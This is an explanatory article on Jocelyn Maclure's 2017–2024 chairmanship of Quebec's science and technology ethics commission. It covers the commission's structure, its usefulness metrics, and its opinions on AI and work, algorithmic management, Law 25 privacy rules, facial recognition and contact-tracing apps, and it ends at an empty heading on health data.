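# Jocelyn Maclure as chair of Quebec's Commission de l'éthique en science et en technologie, 2017 to 2024

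## How the commission works and what its chair does

The Commission de l'éthique en science et en technologie (CEST) is a small public body that advises the government of Quebec on ethical questions in science and technology. Jocelyn Maclure, a political philosopher, was its part-time chair (*président* in French) from January 2017 until early 2024. In those years the commission wrote at length about artificial intelligence (AI), algorithms and personal data. Salaried advisers do most of the drafting, outside experts comment on the work in progress, and a board of thirteen members makes the decisions. A sentence in a commission report is therefore weak evidence of what Maclure thought, unless Maclure signed it or said it elsewhere.

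### Maclure's appointment and departure

Maclure taught for 17 years at Université Laval in Quebec City and became a professor at McGill University in Montreal in 2021, according to McGill's faculty page, *Jocelyn Maclure*. Maclure first worked in ethics and political philosophy, writing a book on secularism with the philosopher Charles Taylor, and later began research on AI.

The Quebec cabinet appointed Maclure member and chair on 17 January 2017, according to CNW Telbec's *Nominations du Conseil des ministres* (2017). The decree, published by Publications du Québec, set a three-year term and named Maclure to succeed Édith Deleury. That term had already expired when the cabinet renewed it in 2020, according to a later decree from Publications du Québec. The cabinet appointed two new members on 6 May 2020, according to CIRANO's *Mélanie Bourassa Forcier and Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin appointed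 members of the Commission* (2020), and probably renewed Maclure's term the same day.

Maclure served about seven years, longer than two three-year terms, because members legally stay in office after their terms expire until the government replaces or reappoints them.

Maclure left at some point between December 2023 and 10 April 2024, but the exact day is harder to establish. Maclure still appeared as chair on a Radio-Canada television special on 7 December 2023. The commission's *Rapport annuel de gestion 2023-2024* (2024) lists Luc Bégin, a philosopher at Université Laval, as chair on 31 March 2024, and counts the chair among five members whom the government replaced during that financial year. The *Rapport annuel de gestion 2024-2025* (2025) dates the replacement of five members to 10 April 2024, after the 2023-2024 financial year had closed. Both reports list five renewals alongside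 the five replacements, so they almost certainly describe the same round of appointments.

### Law, members and money

Quebec created the commission in 2001 and formally instituted it in 2011. For most of Maclure's time as chair, its rules were in sections 64 to 77 of the act on the ministry of higher education, research, science and technology. The commission reprinted those sections in its *Rapport annuel de gestion 2022-2023* (2023). In 2024 the legislature moved the rules into the act on the economy ministry, essentially unchanged.

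Under this law, the commission must advise the minister on ethical issues in science and technology and prompt reflection on those issues among the wider public. The minister can send it a question, but it can also take up a subject on its own initiative. It must communicate its findings and conclusions to the minister, and it may publish them after informing the minister within a reasonable time. The chapter does not give the minister power to block publication.

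The government appoints all thirteen members, including the chair. They must have expertise in ethics and come from university and industrial research, professional practice and civil society. Six members make a quorum, and the commission meets behind closed doors. The government sets the chair's pay, while the other members generally receive only their expenses. The chair administers the commission, directs its staff and votes to break ties.

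Under the commission's code of ethics, members need the chair's express authorisation to represent the commission officially. They also must not publicly express opinions that would damage the commission's credibility or its appearance of impartiality. The chair, working with the secretary general, makes sure that members follow the code.

A secretariat in Quebec City does the daily work. In 2022-2023 it normally consisted of a secretary general, an administrative assistant and five ethics advisers. The commission gave preliminary spending for that year as $768,800, against a budget of $667,500, with more than 90 percent going to pay. In the following year's report, it gave actual spending for 2022-2023 as $681,581, with the entire reduction in salaries. Even at the higher figure, the office is small, and the commission depends on unpaid experts who sit on its working committees.

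Three kinds of text come out of this office:

- An opinion (*avis*) is a full report with recommendations, which the members adopt and the chair sends to the minister.
- A reflection document sets out the ethical questions in a field, usually as groundwork for later opinions. The one on how public decision-makers use scientific information, from June 2022, offered officials a framework for their own decisions and gave the commission a basis for its future advice.
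- A brief (*mémoire*) is a submission to a consultation or a legislative committee that someone else runs, and so it follows someone else's calendar. The government tabled a bill on health information on 7 December 2022, and the commission filed its brief on 31 January 2023.

In CEST-Jeunesse, college students deliberate on a chosen technology and make recommendations. In a message to the minister at the front of the 2022-2023 report, Maclure pointed out that these recommendations do not commit the commission's members. The advisers also write short bulletins called *Éthique Hebdo*, 19 of them in 2022-2023.

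### One opinion from start to finish

Rocheleau-Houle's *Les effets de l'intelligence artificielle sur le monde du travail* (2021), the commission's opinion on AI and work, gives an unusually full account of who did what. David Rocheleau-Houle was an ethics adviser on the commission's staff.

The work began with a reflection document in 2019, which covered two groups of issues: how to distribute the value that AI creates, and how AI changes the organisation of work. The commission judged that these called for different expertise and took the distributive questions first. At its 93rd meeting it set up a working committee and gave it a written mandate, to draft recommendations that would make the arrival of AI in the workplace favour greater distributive justice. (At the 96th meeting the members resolved to study the organisation of work separately. That became another opinion, in November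 2023.)

Guillaume Chicoisne, a scientific adviser at the Montreal data institute IVADO, and the economist Bernard Sinclair-Desgagné chaired the committee. Sinclair-Desgagné left the role in February 2020. Nine outside members joined them. Most were professors, in fields such as economics, taxation, industrial relations and political science, and one was a doctoral student in a robotics laboratory. Rocheleau-Houle took the minutes, did the research and wrote the text, under the direction of the secretary general, Sylvain Pelletier. Four more people reviewed the manuscript before it went to the members: a computer scientist, an economist, a philosopher and a specialist in industrial relations.

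The commission adopted the opinion at its 99th meeting, on 9 April 2021. On 17 June, Maclure sent it to Éric Girard, then minister of both finance and the economy, with a signed one-page letter.

Maclure's role can be inferred from this record and the law. As chair, Maclure directed the staff who wrote the opinion. Maclure is also listed with the working committee, as chair of the commission, but other people led the committee. The choice of subject was shared, because the members approve both the topics and the work plans, as the commission explained in 2025. When the members vote on adopting an opinion, the chair has one of thirteen votes, and a second only to break a tie. The letter to the minister is the only part of the volume that Maclure signed alone. In it, Maclure recommended the opinion as a "fouillée et nuancée" (thorough and nuanced) reflection and said the commission had set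 aside exaggerated and highly speculative views of AI.

Maclure may have had more influence than this. A footnote in the opinion aligns the commission's realistic, "deflationary" approach to AI with an article that Maclure co-wrote in 2018, so the chair's academic work did reach the text. The deliberations are closed, so outsiders can't tell whether Maclure pressed for that or Rocheleau-Houle simply found the article useful. In general, though, the advisers are responsible for most of the process of producing an opinion, according to the commission's 2022-2023 report, which Maclure signed.

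### What happens after delivery

Once the letter has gone out, no section of the chapter obliges the minister to answer the commission's opinion or follow it. Their only scheduled exchange is the commission's annual activity report, which the commission sends to the minister by 31 July and the minister tables in the National Assembly.

This makes influence hard to trace, and under Maclure the commission said so. Its strategic plan for 2021-2026 called for a "rate of usefulness" for its work with decision-makers. To build the measure, staff looked at comparable bodies in Quebec and abroad and reviewed the literature on evaluating public organisations, but they concluded that measuring usefulness objectively was "très difficile, voire impossible" (very difficult, even impossible).

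They argue first that a government can weigh good advice seriously and still decide against it, so a rejected recommendation does not prove that the advice failed. Second, when a government amends a bill in the direction the commission wanted, other people have usually asked for the same thing, or may have, so it is rarely possible to show that the commission's advice directly caused the change. The argument is sound, but it is also convenient for an advisory body, because almost no outcome could then count against the body.

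The commission kept the indicator and its targets anyway, and based the results on a satisfaction survey. The 2023-2024 result was 80 percent, above the target of 74, and came from a single talk. Maclure and the adviser François Boucher gave it on 14 June 2023, on the ethics of AI and data, at a staff conference of Hydro-Québec, the state-owned electricity company. More than 200 people attended and 81 filled in the survey. Respondents rated the talk from 1 to 10 on its documentation, content, explanations and answers, relevance to their daily work, and length. The average was 8 out of 10, which the commission reported as a usefulness of 80 percent.

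The figure therefore means that the minority of the audience who answered liked a talk, not that four in five decision-makers found the commission's advice useful. Only the mark for relevance to daily work came close to measuring usefulness, and it counted for no more than the mark for length. A talk that everyone gave the lowest possible mark would still score 10 percent on this scale. None of the questions concerned the commission's opinions or recommendations. The commission used the same method the next year, under Bégin, and got 85 percent from 17 respondents at one meeting.

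The commission also recorded 56 "interventions" with public decision-makers from 2021-2022 to 2023-2024, against a target of 36. An intervention can be an opinion, a brief, a letter, a meeting with an official, or a seat on an advisory committee. An opinion that took two years to write counts the same as a conference talk, and the examples for 2023-2024 include the Hydro-Québec talk. The examples for 2022-2023 include a brief on medical assistance in dying that Maclure presented as co-chair of a separate expert group, so the count also includes some of his public work outside the commission.

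The count shows only activity and access. Advisers and the chair met regularly with officials, sometimes at the officials' request. In 2023-2024 the health ministry sought the commission's help on two files, and Quebec's financial markets regulator and Hydro-Québec also sought its help. Such requests are better evidence than the total, because an organisation that asks for advice presumably expects it to be useful, but they don't show what the organisation did with the advice.

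The one outside assessment of the commission came from the economy ministry, which evaluated its management and results for 2021 to 2024 to decide whether the state should keep funding it. Maclure was chair for nearly all of that period. The evaluators sent questionnaires to people who had used the commission's services and to experts who had contributed to its work, received testimonials from satisfied clients, and checked performance against the strategic plan's targets. According to the commission's own summary, they found the work useful and the funding justified. But the people who answered had all chosen to work with the commission, and the targets included the two indicators just described.

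### Staff turnover and a late opinion

The commission's more immediate problem was keeping the people who write the opinions. No regular employee left voluntarily in 2020-2021. The next year the departure rate was 60 percent, in a team that averaged five. It fell to 14 percent in 2022-2023 (one out of seven) and rose to 43 percent in 2023-2024 (three out of seven). A single departure changes the rate a lot in an office this small, but the losses mattered because each adviser handles whole projects. The secretary general also left in the summer of 2022, and the successor didn't start until November. By February 2024 the post was vacant again and an adviser was filling in.

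The commission acknowledged in 2023 that it had rarely had a full team of advisers since the summer of 2021. It said turnover had slowed some projects and forced it to prioritize, which delayed others, but it did not name them. By 31 March 2023 it had a full team for the first time in a long while. A year later the secretariat was down to four people, including the interim secretary general.

In its 2022-2023 report, under Maclure, the commission said it was preparing an opinion on the environmental effects of digital technology and AI, and expected to publish it in 2023-2024. In the next report, under Bégin, it moved the date to autumn 2024. The opinion, on digital sobriety, meaning restraint in how a society produces and uses digital technology, came out on 15 October 2024 with 16 recommendations, which the commission announced in *Des recommandations pour une sobriété numérique au Québec*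 (2024). The commission called for better public information on the environmental effects of digital technology, stronger standards for reusing, repairing and recycling devices, and more responsibility for producers. Turnover is a plausible cause of the delay, though the commission did not attribute the delay to it.

Work on this opinion started under Maclure and ended under Bégin, so crediting it to either alone would be a mistake. The advisers did much of the groundwork while Maclure was chair, including bulletins on digital sobriety in May and June 2023. Bégin was chair when the opinion appeared and presented it on a podcast. Bégin and the interim secretary general also discussed the recommendations with officials from the ministry of cybersecurity and digital affairs.

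## AI at work: automation, inequality and management by algorithm

The commission published three texts on AI and work: a reflection document in 2019, an opinion on automation and social justice in June 2021, and an opinion on algorithmic management (the use of software to supervise and coordinate workers) on 15 November 2023. In the 2021 opinion, Rocheleau-Houle explained that the 2019 document and the 2018 article that Maclure co-wrote had shown the need for a deeper analysis.

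### Why the commission wrote two opinions

In 2019, the commission outlined AI's effects on employment in a set of infographics, *Les effets de l'IA sur l'emploi*. Routine tasks, whether manual or cognitive, are easier to automate, and less qualified workers are more at risk. Temporary and on-demand work could grow. Machines could assist workers, assign them tasks or act as their "colleagues", and managers could use software to predict employees' behaviour, analyse their mood and help choose among job candidates. The ethical questions included who should profit from the value AI generates and who may set working conditions.

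The Fédération des travailleurs et travailleuses du Québec, a union federation, sent the commission a reply in March 2020. In *Pour une transition numérique juste des milieux de travail* (2020), the federation praised the document's quality and asked for closer analysis of surveillance, deskilling and the limits of labour law.

Besides the difference in expertise, Rocheleau-Houle gave two reasons for splitting the subject. Covering every effect of AI on work in one opinion would have been too ambitious, and the sharing of gains and losses looked like the more pressing problem. The split also fits what a government can do, since it can redistribute income through taxes and benefits, while the organisation of work depends largely on employers and employees. But it meant that in 2021 the commission set aside the question of tools that assign tasks to workers or collect data on them without their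 explicit consent. It formed a committee on those questions early that year, and the resulting opinion took almost three years to appear.

### From job studies to an "amplifying effect"

The 2021 opinion starts from widely differing estimates of how many jobs machines could take over. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were in fields that were highly automatable within two decades. Two studies for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, estimated the share at 9 percent across 21 countries and 14 percent across 32. In the second study, "highly automatable" meant an automation risk above 70 percent. Another 32 percent of jobs faced a risk of 50 to 70 percent, enough to change them considerably.

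Canadian estimates vary just as widely. Lamb, who reused Frey and Osborne's approach in 2016, found that 42 percent of jobs were at high risk but only 1 percent could be entirely automated. In 2020, Frenette and Frank of Statistics Canada found that 10.6 percent of workers held jobs at high risk and that 29.1 percent of jobs could change significantly.

These figures are all estimates of what technology could do, not forecasts of job losses. Employers may still find the technology too expensive, lack the data to train it or run into legal limits. The size of Quebec's businesses might slow adoption further, since 99.8 percent of them have fewer than 500 employees, and more than half of those have fewer than five.

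The commission expected AI to change jobs more often than eliminate them. In a call centre, for example, chatbots could handle routine requests and leave the complicated ones to staff. An employee who likes complicated cases would benefit, but would be worse off if the software handled those cases and left people to check its output or clean its data.

The commission also expected AI to create new jobs, as earlier technologies had, but not necessarily in the same place, at the same time or for the same people. It quoted Frey's warning that for displaced workers the short term can last a lifetime. Once software does part of a job, an employer can more easily hand the rest to temporary workers and pay them by the task.

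These changes would affect a labour market that is already unequal. Several of the studies found that people with lower pay and less education were more exposed to automation, and OECD data showed that they also had less access to training. Skilled workers could use AI to earn more. Radiologists paid per procedure, for instance, could do more procedures in a day. Investors in successful AI companies could also gain. The commission described AI's effect as amplifying because AI would be one cause of inequality among several and would mostly widen existing gaps.

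It measured those gaps with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has everything). Quebec's figure after tax rose from 0.269 in 1990 to 0.294 in 2000, then fell to 0.283 in 2018. Before taxes and government transfers, the 2018 figure was 0.434, so taxes and transfers were already removing about a third of the measured inequality. That supports the commission's view that Quebec could deal with automation through its existing redistributive tools.

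The argument is weakest where it assumes that skilled workers will fare better. The commission accepted that AI could change highly skilled jobs too, but thought the people in them were better placed to adapt. This was easier to believe in 2021, when the commission described AI systems as needing retraining for each new task. By April 2026 the Comité consultatif du travail et de la main-d'œuvre, a body of union and employer representatives that advises Quebec's labour minister, was describing AI that could speed up legal research, the analysis of evidence and drafting, though it also warned about invented case law (CCTM, 2026). If AI lowers pay for such work, help aimed at the least qualified workers will miss some of the people who lose income.

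### Reasoning under uncertainty

Most of AI's effects were still unknown, so the commission took up problems that it had "de bonnes raisons de croire" (good reasons to believe) would arise. It did not claim to know that AI would increase inequality.

The commission concluded that AI might widen the gap between men and women, but called this an ethical risk without empirical confirmation. Women made up only 24 percent of AI professionals in Canada, which suggested that men would get more of the good new jobs. But women were 56 percent of Quebec's university graduates in 2020, and a US study had found that growth in well-paid cognitive work had mainly benefited women.

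It used the same test to play down the risk of mass unemployment, which it had good reason to think unlikely for now. This was one reason it did not recommend a universal guaranteed income. It also doubted that such an income would help a society with a fairly solid safety net, and feared that the policy would cost too much and endanger existing protections.

"Good reasons" is a loose standard that specifies no probability. It is adequate for deciding what to study but a weak justification for spending public money, which may be why the commission made two of its costlier proposals conditional on the effects AI turns out to have.

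### What the worst-off are owed

To get from these risks to policy, the commission needed a view of fair distribution, and it took one from the philosopher John Rawls. Under Rawls's difference principle, inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off. Rocheleau-Houle illustrated this with a society of three people:

| Income of | Situation A | Situation B | Situation C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
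| Person x | $10,000 | $15,000 | $12,000 |
| Person y | $10,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Person z | $10,000 | $80,000 | $150,000 |
| All three together | $30,000 | $125,000 | $192,000 |

Moving from A to B is acceptable because x, the poorest, gains $5,000. Moving from B to C is unacceptable because x loses $3,000, even though total income rises from $125,000 to $192,000. The reason x is poor doesn't matter, which the commission liked because it avoids arguments about which poor people deserve help.

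The commission also saw a gap in the principle, which would allow one person to gain a dollar while another gained a million. Citing research that links large inequalities to poor health, the commission argued that such inequalities can do harm even when the poorest are better off, and that they can also worsen crime and weaken trust. So it wanted to track inequality as well as poverty.

Money alone may not be enough. The commission added the idea of capabilities, meaning what a person is actually able to do, not just formally allowed to do. A free course is of little use to a worker who can't read well enough to follow it or can't get the time off. The commission based its training proposals on this idea. It proposed worker participation for a separate reason, that people should have a say in decisions that change their jobs.

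The eleven recommendations fall into five groups:

| Group | Recommendation to the Quebec government | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 1. Collect and analyse data on AI's effects on work and vulnerable people, with the province's statistics institute | At once |
| Measurement | 2. Assess how public investment and tax measures for AI affect productivity, precarity and inequality | At once |
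| Income support and tax | 3. Introduce universal and targeted measures against precarity and inequality, whatever happens with guaranteed income | At once |
| Income support and tax | 4. Increase the work-premium tax credit | If AI contributes to greater inequality and precarity |
| Income support and tax | 5. Improve income support and avoid cuts for the worst-off | At once |
| Income support and tax | 6. Revise taxes to pay for more redistribution | If AI-related automation visibly worsens precarity and inequality |
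| Employment insurance and labour standards | 7. Press Ottawa to cover atypical workers, including gig workers, automatically | At once |
| Employment insurance and labour standards | 8. Extend labour standards to atypical workers and make collective representation possible for all | At once |
| Training | 9. Create or improve programmes for training and retraining | At once |
| Training | 10. Widen access to vocational training and career guidance | At once |
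| Worker participation | 11. Encourage workers' participation in technological change and consider giving them rights to it | At once |

The commission preferred that new revenue come from inheritance taxes, or from higher sales taxes with compensation for the poorest. It rejected a tax on robots because it thought this would discourage innovation, single out one kind of automation and perhaps leave less wealth to share.

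Much of this would make sense without AI. The commission conceded in a footnote that its ethical position could apply to other technologies, and its case for helping people who live alone relied on their existing poverty. The immediate recommendations are stronger because they don't depend on a forecast, but they are also less specific to AI.

### The work premium in practice

The work premium is a refundable tax credit for people with low earnings. In 2020, the general version paid a single person at most $914. It began to shrink when income passed $10,864 and reached zero at $20,005, so each extra dollar of income in that range reduced the premium by about ten cents.

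A single person who earns $18,000 and has no other income receives a premium of about $200. If the employer automates some of the person's tasks and cuts their hours, so that their pay falls to $14,000, the premium rises to about $600. The increase replaces about $400 of the $4,000 in lost wages. Someone whose pay falls from $30,000 to $22,000 gets no premium, and neither does someone who has no work at all that year.

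The commission wanted the government to consider raising both the rate and the maximum of the premium, so that more people would qualify and the poorest would receive more. If the maximum doubled and the premium still shrank by ten cents per dollar, the person who now earns $22,000 would get about $710. The person whose pay fell from $18,000 to $14,000 would have more money before and after the drop, but would still recover only $400 of the loss. So although the premium is a good way to top up low pay, it insures workers poorly against falling pay. The commission also saw that employers could exploit the premium by offering low wages or few hours, so it called for a higher minimum wage and measures to favour full-time work alongside any increase in the premium.

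It is also unclear when the increase would start. The commission named indicators of inequality and poverty but set no threshold for acting on them, and AI has to be part of the cause. Rocheleau-Houle acknowledged that AI's effects are often hard to separate from those of other technologies. Separating them would be even harder in the economy that CCTM described in April 2026, where a tariff war was hurting jobs, an ageing population was leaving thousands of positions to fill, and AI was spreading very fast. Inequality could rise or fall there for reasons unrelated to AI. That description alone is not enough to trigger the two conditional recommendations or rule them out. Both depend on the first recommendation, which is to measure AI's effects in enough detail to distinguish them from other influences.

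### Management by algorithm

The 2023 opinion was about how work is organised. In its annual report for 2023-2024, the Commission de l'éthique en science et en technologie defined algorithmic management as the use of computer algorithms, including those based on AI, to supervise and coordinate employees and teams. The software may advise a manager or make decisions automatically. Employers can use it to monitor staff, select candidates, evaluate performance, set targets, and allocate tasks and schedules.

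The commission recognised that these tools could raise productivity, and identified several risks:

- **Surveillance.** Software that scores performance or hands out tasks needs data about what people are doing, which gives employers a reason to monitor them more closely.
- **Unequal power and information.** The employer can know what a system records and what it is for, while the employee may see only the result. With some forms of machine learning, even the manager may be unable to explain why the system advised against hiring someone.
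- **Discrimination.** The 2021 opinion had already given the example of software that sets pay rises. If its training data favoured men, it may give men larger rises.
- **Lost autonomy and well-being.** When a system assigns the tasks and the hours, workers have less say over how they organise their day.

The commission advised decision-makers on how best to regulate these tools and encourage a balanced dialogue about introducing and using them. It also urged managers, employees, unions, joint sector associations and civil society groups to take up the issues and assess its proposals themselves. It had addressed its 2021 recommendations to the Quebec government, but this time it was also trying to reach the people who would negotiate over the software.

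### Endorsement, consultation and the law

The government had asked the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec to lead a public reflection on governing AI. The Conseil delivered its final report, *Prêt pour l'IA* (Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy, 2024), on 5 February 2024, less than three months after the opinion was published. *Prêt pour l'IA* called for a framework law on AI in the public and private sectors and an independent authority to apply it. According to the Commission, it also explicitly encouraged the government to implement the recommendations on algorithmic management.

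The endorsement was real but not entirely external. Guillaume Pelletier, one of the commission's ethics advisers, sat on the working group on employment alongside union and business representatives (Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, 2024). Maclure co-led another part of the exercise.

Quebec's labour ministry then held a consultation on digital technology in the workplace, from 6 December 2024 to 26 January 2025. It covered the ethical use of AI in managing staff, the subject of the 2023 opinion, but excluded employment and labour shortages. The job losses that had partly motivated the 2021 opinion were therefore outside its scope.

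The CSQ, a union federation, asked the ministry to implement all of the commission's recommendations on algorithmic management. The SFPQ, a public service union, proposed annual audits of workplace AI, covering its effects on professional autonomy, workload and skills. The Ordre des CRHA, the professional order for human resources advisers, wanted tighter limits on surveillance technology and clearer responsibility among the designer, the client and the user of a system. Its members are among the likely users of these tools. Researchers also took part. *Consultation sur la transformation des milieux de travail par le numérique* (Lévesque, Garneau and colleagues, 2025) dealt with automated task allocation, evaluation, surveillance and discipline. Tania Saba, one of the researchers, had reviewed the manuscript of the 2021 opinion.

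Some groups asked for new legislation in their submissions, and others opposed it. In October 2025 the labour minister, Jean Boulet, asked the CCTM for recommendations that both sides could accept. Four union and four employer representatives met 14 times, and on 9 April 2026 the full committee agreed on 18 recommendations. On algorithmic management, CCTM called for "saines pratiques de gouvernance" (sound governance practices) that make automated decisions more transparent and easier to explain. It also wanted human judgment to keep an essential role, and asked the ministry to produce a guide for workplaces.

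To reach agreement, the committee weakened or set aside proposals from the Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI), Quebec's privacy regulator. The CAI wanted to require employers to disclose their AI and surveillance tools in their privacy policies, but the committee only asked it to update its guide to writing such policies. The CAI also wanted to require employers to tell staff when they intended to automate decisions, and the committee preferred that the CAI encourage them to do so. The CAI proposed banning emotion recognition at work, most biometric categorisation and fully automated decisions with major effects on employees. The committee endorsed no ban, and answered that privacy law already covered biometric categorisation. As one of the unions on the committee, the CSQ had agreed to a text much more cautious than its own submission.

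The CCTM's definition of algorithmic management and its list of concerns resemble the commission's, but this is weak evidence that the commission influenced it. The committee consulted eight organisations and experts, but not the commission. The committee did hear from the Conseil de l'innovation and from Saba, so some of the commission's work may have reached it indirectly.

In April 2026, the committee's inventory of Quebec labour law consisted of general statutes on subjects such as labour standards, privacy and human rights, with none written specifically for AI at work. The most relevant recent change was a 2021 health and safety reform that extended prevention mechanisms to all workplaces. A regulation setting out the details took effect in October 2025. Employers must now identify and analyse psychosocial risks, including heavy workloads and lack of autonomy, and the committee saw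 this as a practical way to deal with AI. Quebec passed the reform two years before the commission's opinion on algorithmic management, so the opinion can't have prompted it. The ministry was still analysing the submissions from its consultation. On whether AI required changes to labour law, unions and employers agreed only that the question needed more work.

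## Personal data, health records and automated decisions

In May 2020 the commission answered a consultation by the privacy regulator, the CAI, on how privacy law should deal with AI. The adviser Nathalie Torrès-Parent drafted the commission's brief, *Réponse au document de consultation sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2020), which comments on the CAI's proposals one by one. Because the proposals were the CAI's, the brief is most informative about the commission's own views where the commission disagreed or added a condition.

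### The brief to the privacy regulator

Inferred information is personal information that a system deduces about someone instead of collecting it from them, as when a shop works out from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant. The CAI proposed that organisations infer only what they need. The commission agreed but thought this test too weak, because a public body can need an inference for a programme that uses it unacceptably. It wanted organisations to justify their inferences in advance by showing that the data suit the purpose, the result is relevant and morally acceptable, and the method is reliable. The idea came from the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who call it a right to reasonable inferences. A right to complain afterwards often comes too late, because the organisation may already have shared the data with others who draw their own inferences.

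The commission disagreed with the CAI on two points. The CAI wanted to ban profiling based on sensitive information such as health, ethnic origin or political opinions, with exceptions set by law. The commission preferred to judge profiling by its purpose, because almost any data can reveal something sensitive once combined, and because some profiling is justified, for instance in public health. The CAI also suggested that people should not have to prove an inference wrong before having it corrected. The commission feared abuse and suggested that people might first have to show harm or ask for a review.

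On the other main proposals it mostly said yes, with reservations:

- **Profiling off by default.** This favours real consent, since people have to switch profiling on. But it might also disable systems that serve the public, such as fraud detection.
- **Disclosure.** Organisations should tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and when it will infer things about them. The commission doubted that this was always realistic in medical care, or in public health, where data come from many sources and it is unclear who should do the telling.
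- **Explanation.** People should be able to learn the main factors behind a decision. The commission distinguished explaining how a system works from explaining why its result is justified, and gave more weight to the second. Here it cited Maclure and Saint-Pierre's *Le nouvel âge de l'intelligence artificielle* (2018), so Maclure's academic work entered this text too.
- **Human review.** A person should be able to have a human re-examine an automated decision. The commission suggested extending this to very small businesses, which a fraud detector might flag by mistake.
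- **Access to code.** The CAI should be able to inspect algorithms, with protection for trade secrets. In a 2016 opinion on high-frequency trading, the commission had asked regulators to archive trading algorithms so that they could check them after an incident.

An invented case shows how these positions are related. A woman who lives alone applies for a housing benefit for single people. The agency's system compares her electricity use with that of similar flats, infers that a second adult lives there, and refuses her. Her electricity use is high because her flat is badly insulated and she heats it with electricity.

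Under the commission's approach, the agency would have had to defend this inference before using it, and someone might have noticed that insulation affects electricity use as much as the number of residents does. The agency would also have told her when she applied that a system would draw inferences and make the decision. After the refusal, she could have asked for the main factors and learned that her electricity use had counted against her. That would explain how the system works, but not why high electricity use is a fair reason to refuse someone a benefit, which the commission cared about more.

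She could then ask an employee to review the decision. If the employee found the mistake, the agency should also trace its cause and update the system so that it doesn't refuse other tenants for the same reason. The CAI could examine the code and all the decisions to see whether the system was refusing people in poorly insulated buildings more often, which nobody could tell from one file.

The commission's position on corrections is the least convincing part. This woman can easily show harm because she lost a benefit. But if the agency had only stored the false inference that she lives with a partner, she could not yet show harm, and the record could stay in her file until it harmed her.

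### What Law 25 enacted

The National Assembly passed Quebec's privacy reform, Bill 64, now known as Law 25, in September 2021. Its rules on automated decisions took effect in September 2023.

| Subject | Commission's position in May 2020 | Law 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of profiling | Include the use of non-personal data | Personal information only |
| Profiling off by default | Yes, with doubts about cases such as fraud detection | An organisation that collects data with profiling technology must tell people about it and how to activate it |
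| Inferences | Justify them in advance | No separate test |
| Notice of automated decisions | When collecting the data, where realistic | At the latest when communicating the decision |
| Explanation | Main factors, and above all the justification | On request, the information used, the reasons and the main factors |
| Human review | Yes, perhaps for small businesses too | A chance to submit observations to an employee who can review the decision |
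| Regulator's access to code | Yes, with safeguards | No specific right to code, but a general power to demand information and documents |
| Privacy impact assessment | Before any AI system uses personal information, with an assessment of the algorithm's impact | Before new or overhauled information systems, with no separate assessment of the algorithm |

The law comes close to the commission's position on explanations but falls well short of it on inferences. Its rules on automated decisions also leave a gap, because they cover only decisions based *exclusively* on automated processing. If an official glances at the system's result and signs the refusal, the woman in the example loses the specific rights to an explanation and to put her case to someone who can review the decision, even though the system in practice made it.

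The similarities are weak evidence of the commission's influence. The government introduced Bill 64 in June 2020, about a month after the brief, when most of the drafting must have been done. The CAI had made the underlying proposals itself, and European law already contained similar rights. The bill also covered much more than AI. In *My Appearance to discuss Bill 64* (2020), the privacy lawyer Éloïse Gratton, who testified on it that September, described higher penalties, new security standards and stricter rules for sending data abroad.

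### Faces and phones

In October 2020, the commission published a report on facial recognition, *Les enjeux éthiques soulevés par la reconnaissance faciale* (Charbonneau, Cliche and Rocheleau-Houle, 2020). Thirteen students from four colleges began working on the subject in autumn 2019 and deliberated in Quebec City in January 2020. Two advisers and an intern wrote up the results, but the students made the recommendations.

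The students defined facial recognition broadly. It included systems that guess someone's age, gender or emotions without identifying them. They made ten recommendations, among them that:

- people should be able to consent to facial recognition, as far as possible, and to refuse it without consequences;
- anyone using it for security should show that it is effective, necessary and proportionate;
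- a human should always be involved in decisions that could cause harm;
- Quebec should have an AI oversight body and a compulsory approval process for facial recognition applications;
- the government should build its own expertise in AI and data storage, so as not to depend on private companies.

The phrase "as far as possible" allows a large exception. A traveller can choose between a face scanner and a border officer, but people in a crowd can't object before a camera scans their faces. In such places, protection must depend mainly on the test of necessity and proportionality. The students were firmer about the home, where they wanted no facial recognition without the resident's express consent, apart from exceptions in criminal law.

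In a signed preamble, Maclure promised to pass the students' recommendations on to the authorities, but did not endorse each one. Maclure warned that some might be hard to carry out and insisted that their aims still had to be met, though the means could be flexible.

In a letter of 23 November 2021 on the bill creating a ministry of cybersecurity and digital affairs, Maclure argued that public salaries couldn't compete with private ones and that the state had become too dependent on outside firms. Maclure urged the new ministry to build enough expertise to assess its needs, write its own calls for tender and supervise contractors. Maclure also asked for an explicit duty to reduce ethical risks and for digital ethics specialists on the government's expert committee.

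The pandemic had meanwhile made the question of consent more urgent. On 1 April 2020 the commission set up a special committee on using digital technology and AI to track COVID-19. Two days later, in the notice *Les enjeux éthiques soulevés par la COVID-19* (2020), Université Laval offered journalists interviews with Maclure on subjects including tracking technology. The notice did not include any of Maclure's views.

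The committee examined COVI, an app proposed by the Montreal AI institute Mila. The committee's working paper, *Conditions d'acceptabilité éthique*, set out provisional conditions for such an app. Its designers should consider what makes it reliable, respect people's autonomy and dignity, and protect privacy from the design stage through the whole life of the app and its data. Governance should be clear and allow for consulting outside bodies that could evaluate and monitor the app. The commission published its final report, *Les enjeux éthiques de l'utilisation d'une application mobile de traçage des contacts*, by Dominic Cliche and Torrès-Parent, the same year.

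The brief to the CAI probably reuses a passage from the contact-tracing project. The passage calls for limits on distributing "l'application", although the brief isn't about an app, and Torrès-Parent worked on both subjects. It follows a list of conditions for valid consent, which people must give actively, freely and knowingly, for a specific purpose and period, and must be able to withdraw.

The government ran an online consultation from 8 July to 2 August 2020 and scheduled hearings for mid-August. The Ligue des droits et libertés (2020), a civil liberties group, criticised the midsummer timing. After the hearings, the government decided to hold off on launching an app but keep one ready for a second wave. According to its release on Newswire.ca, the app would be voluntary and anonymous, and would use Bluetooth to detect nearby phones, without GPS or facial recognition. Users could switch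 it off or delete it, and those who tested positive could choose whether to enter a code that would alert people they had been near.

About six weeks later, infections were rising and the government changed its mind. Quebec adopted the federal app, COVID Alert, rather than COVI. The planned safeguards overlap with the committee's conditions, but they can't be credited to the commission alone, because experts, opposition members and civil society groups had also pressed the government on privacy.

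### Health data: from the mandate to the opinion

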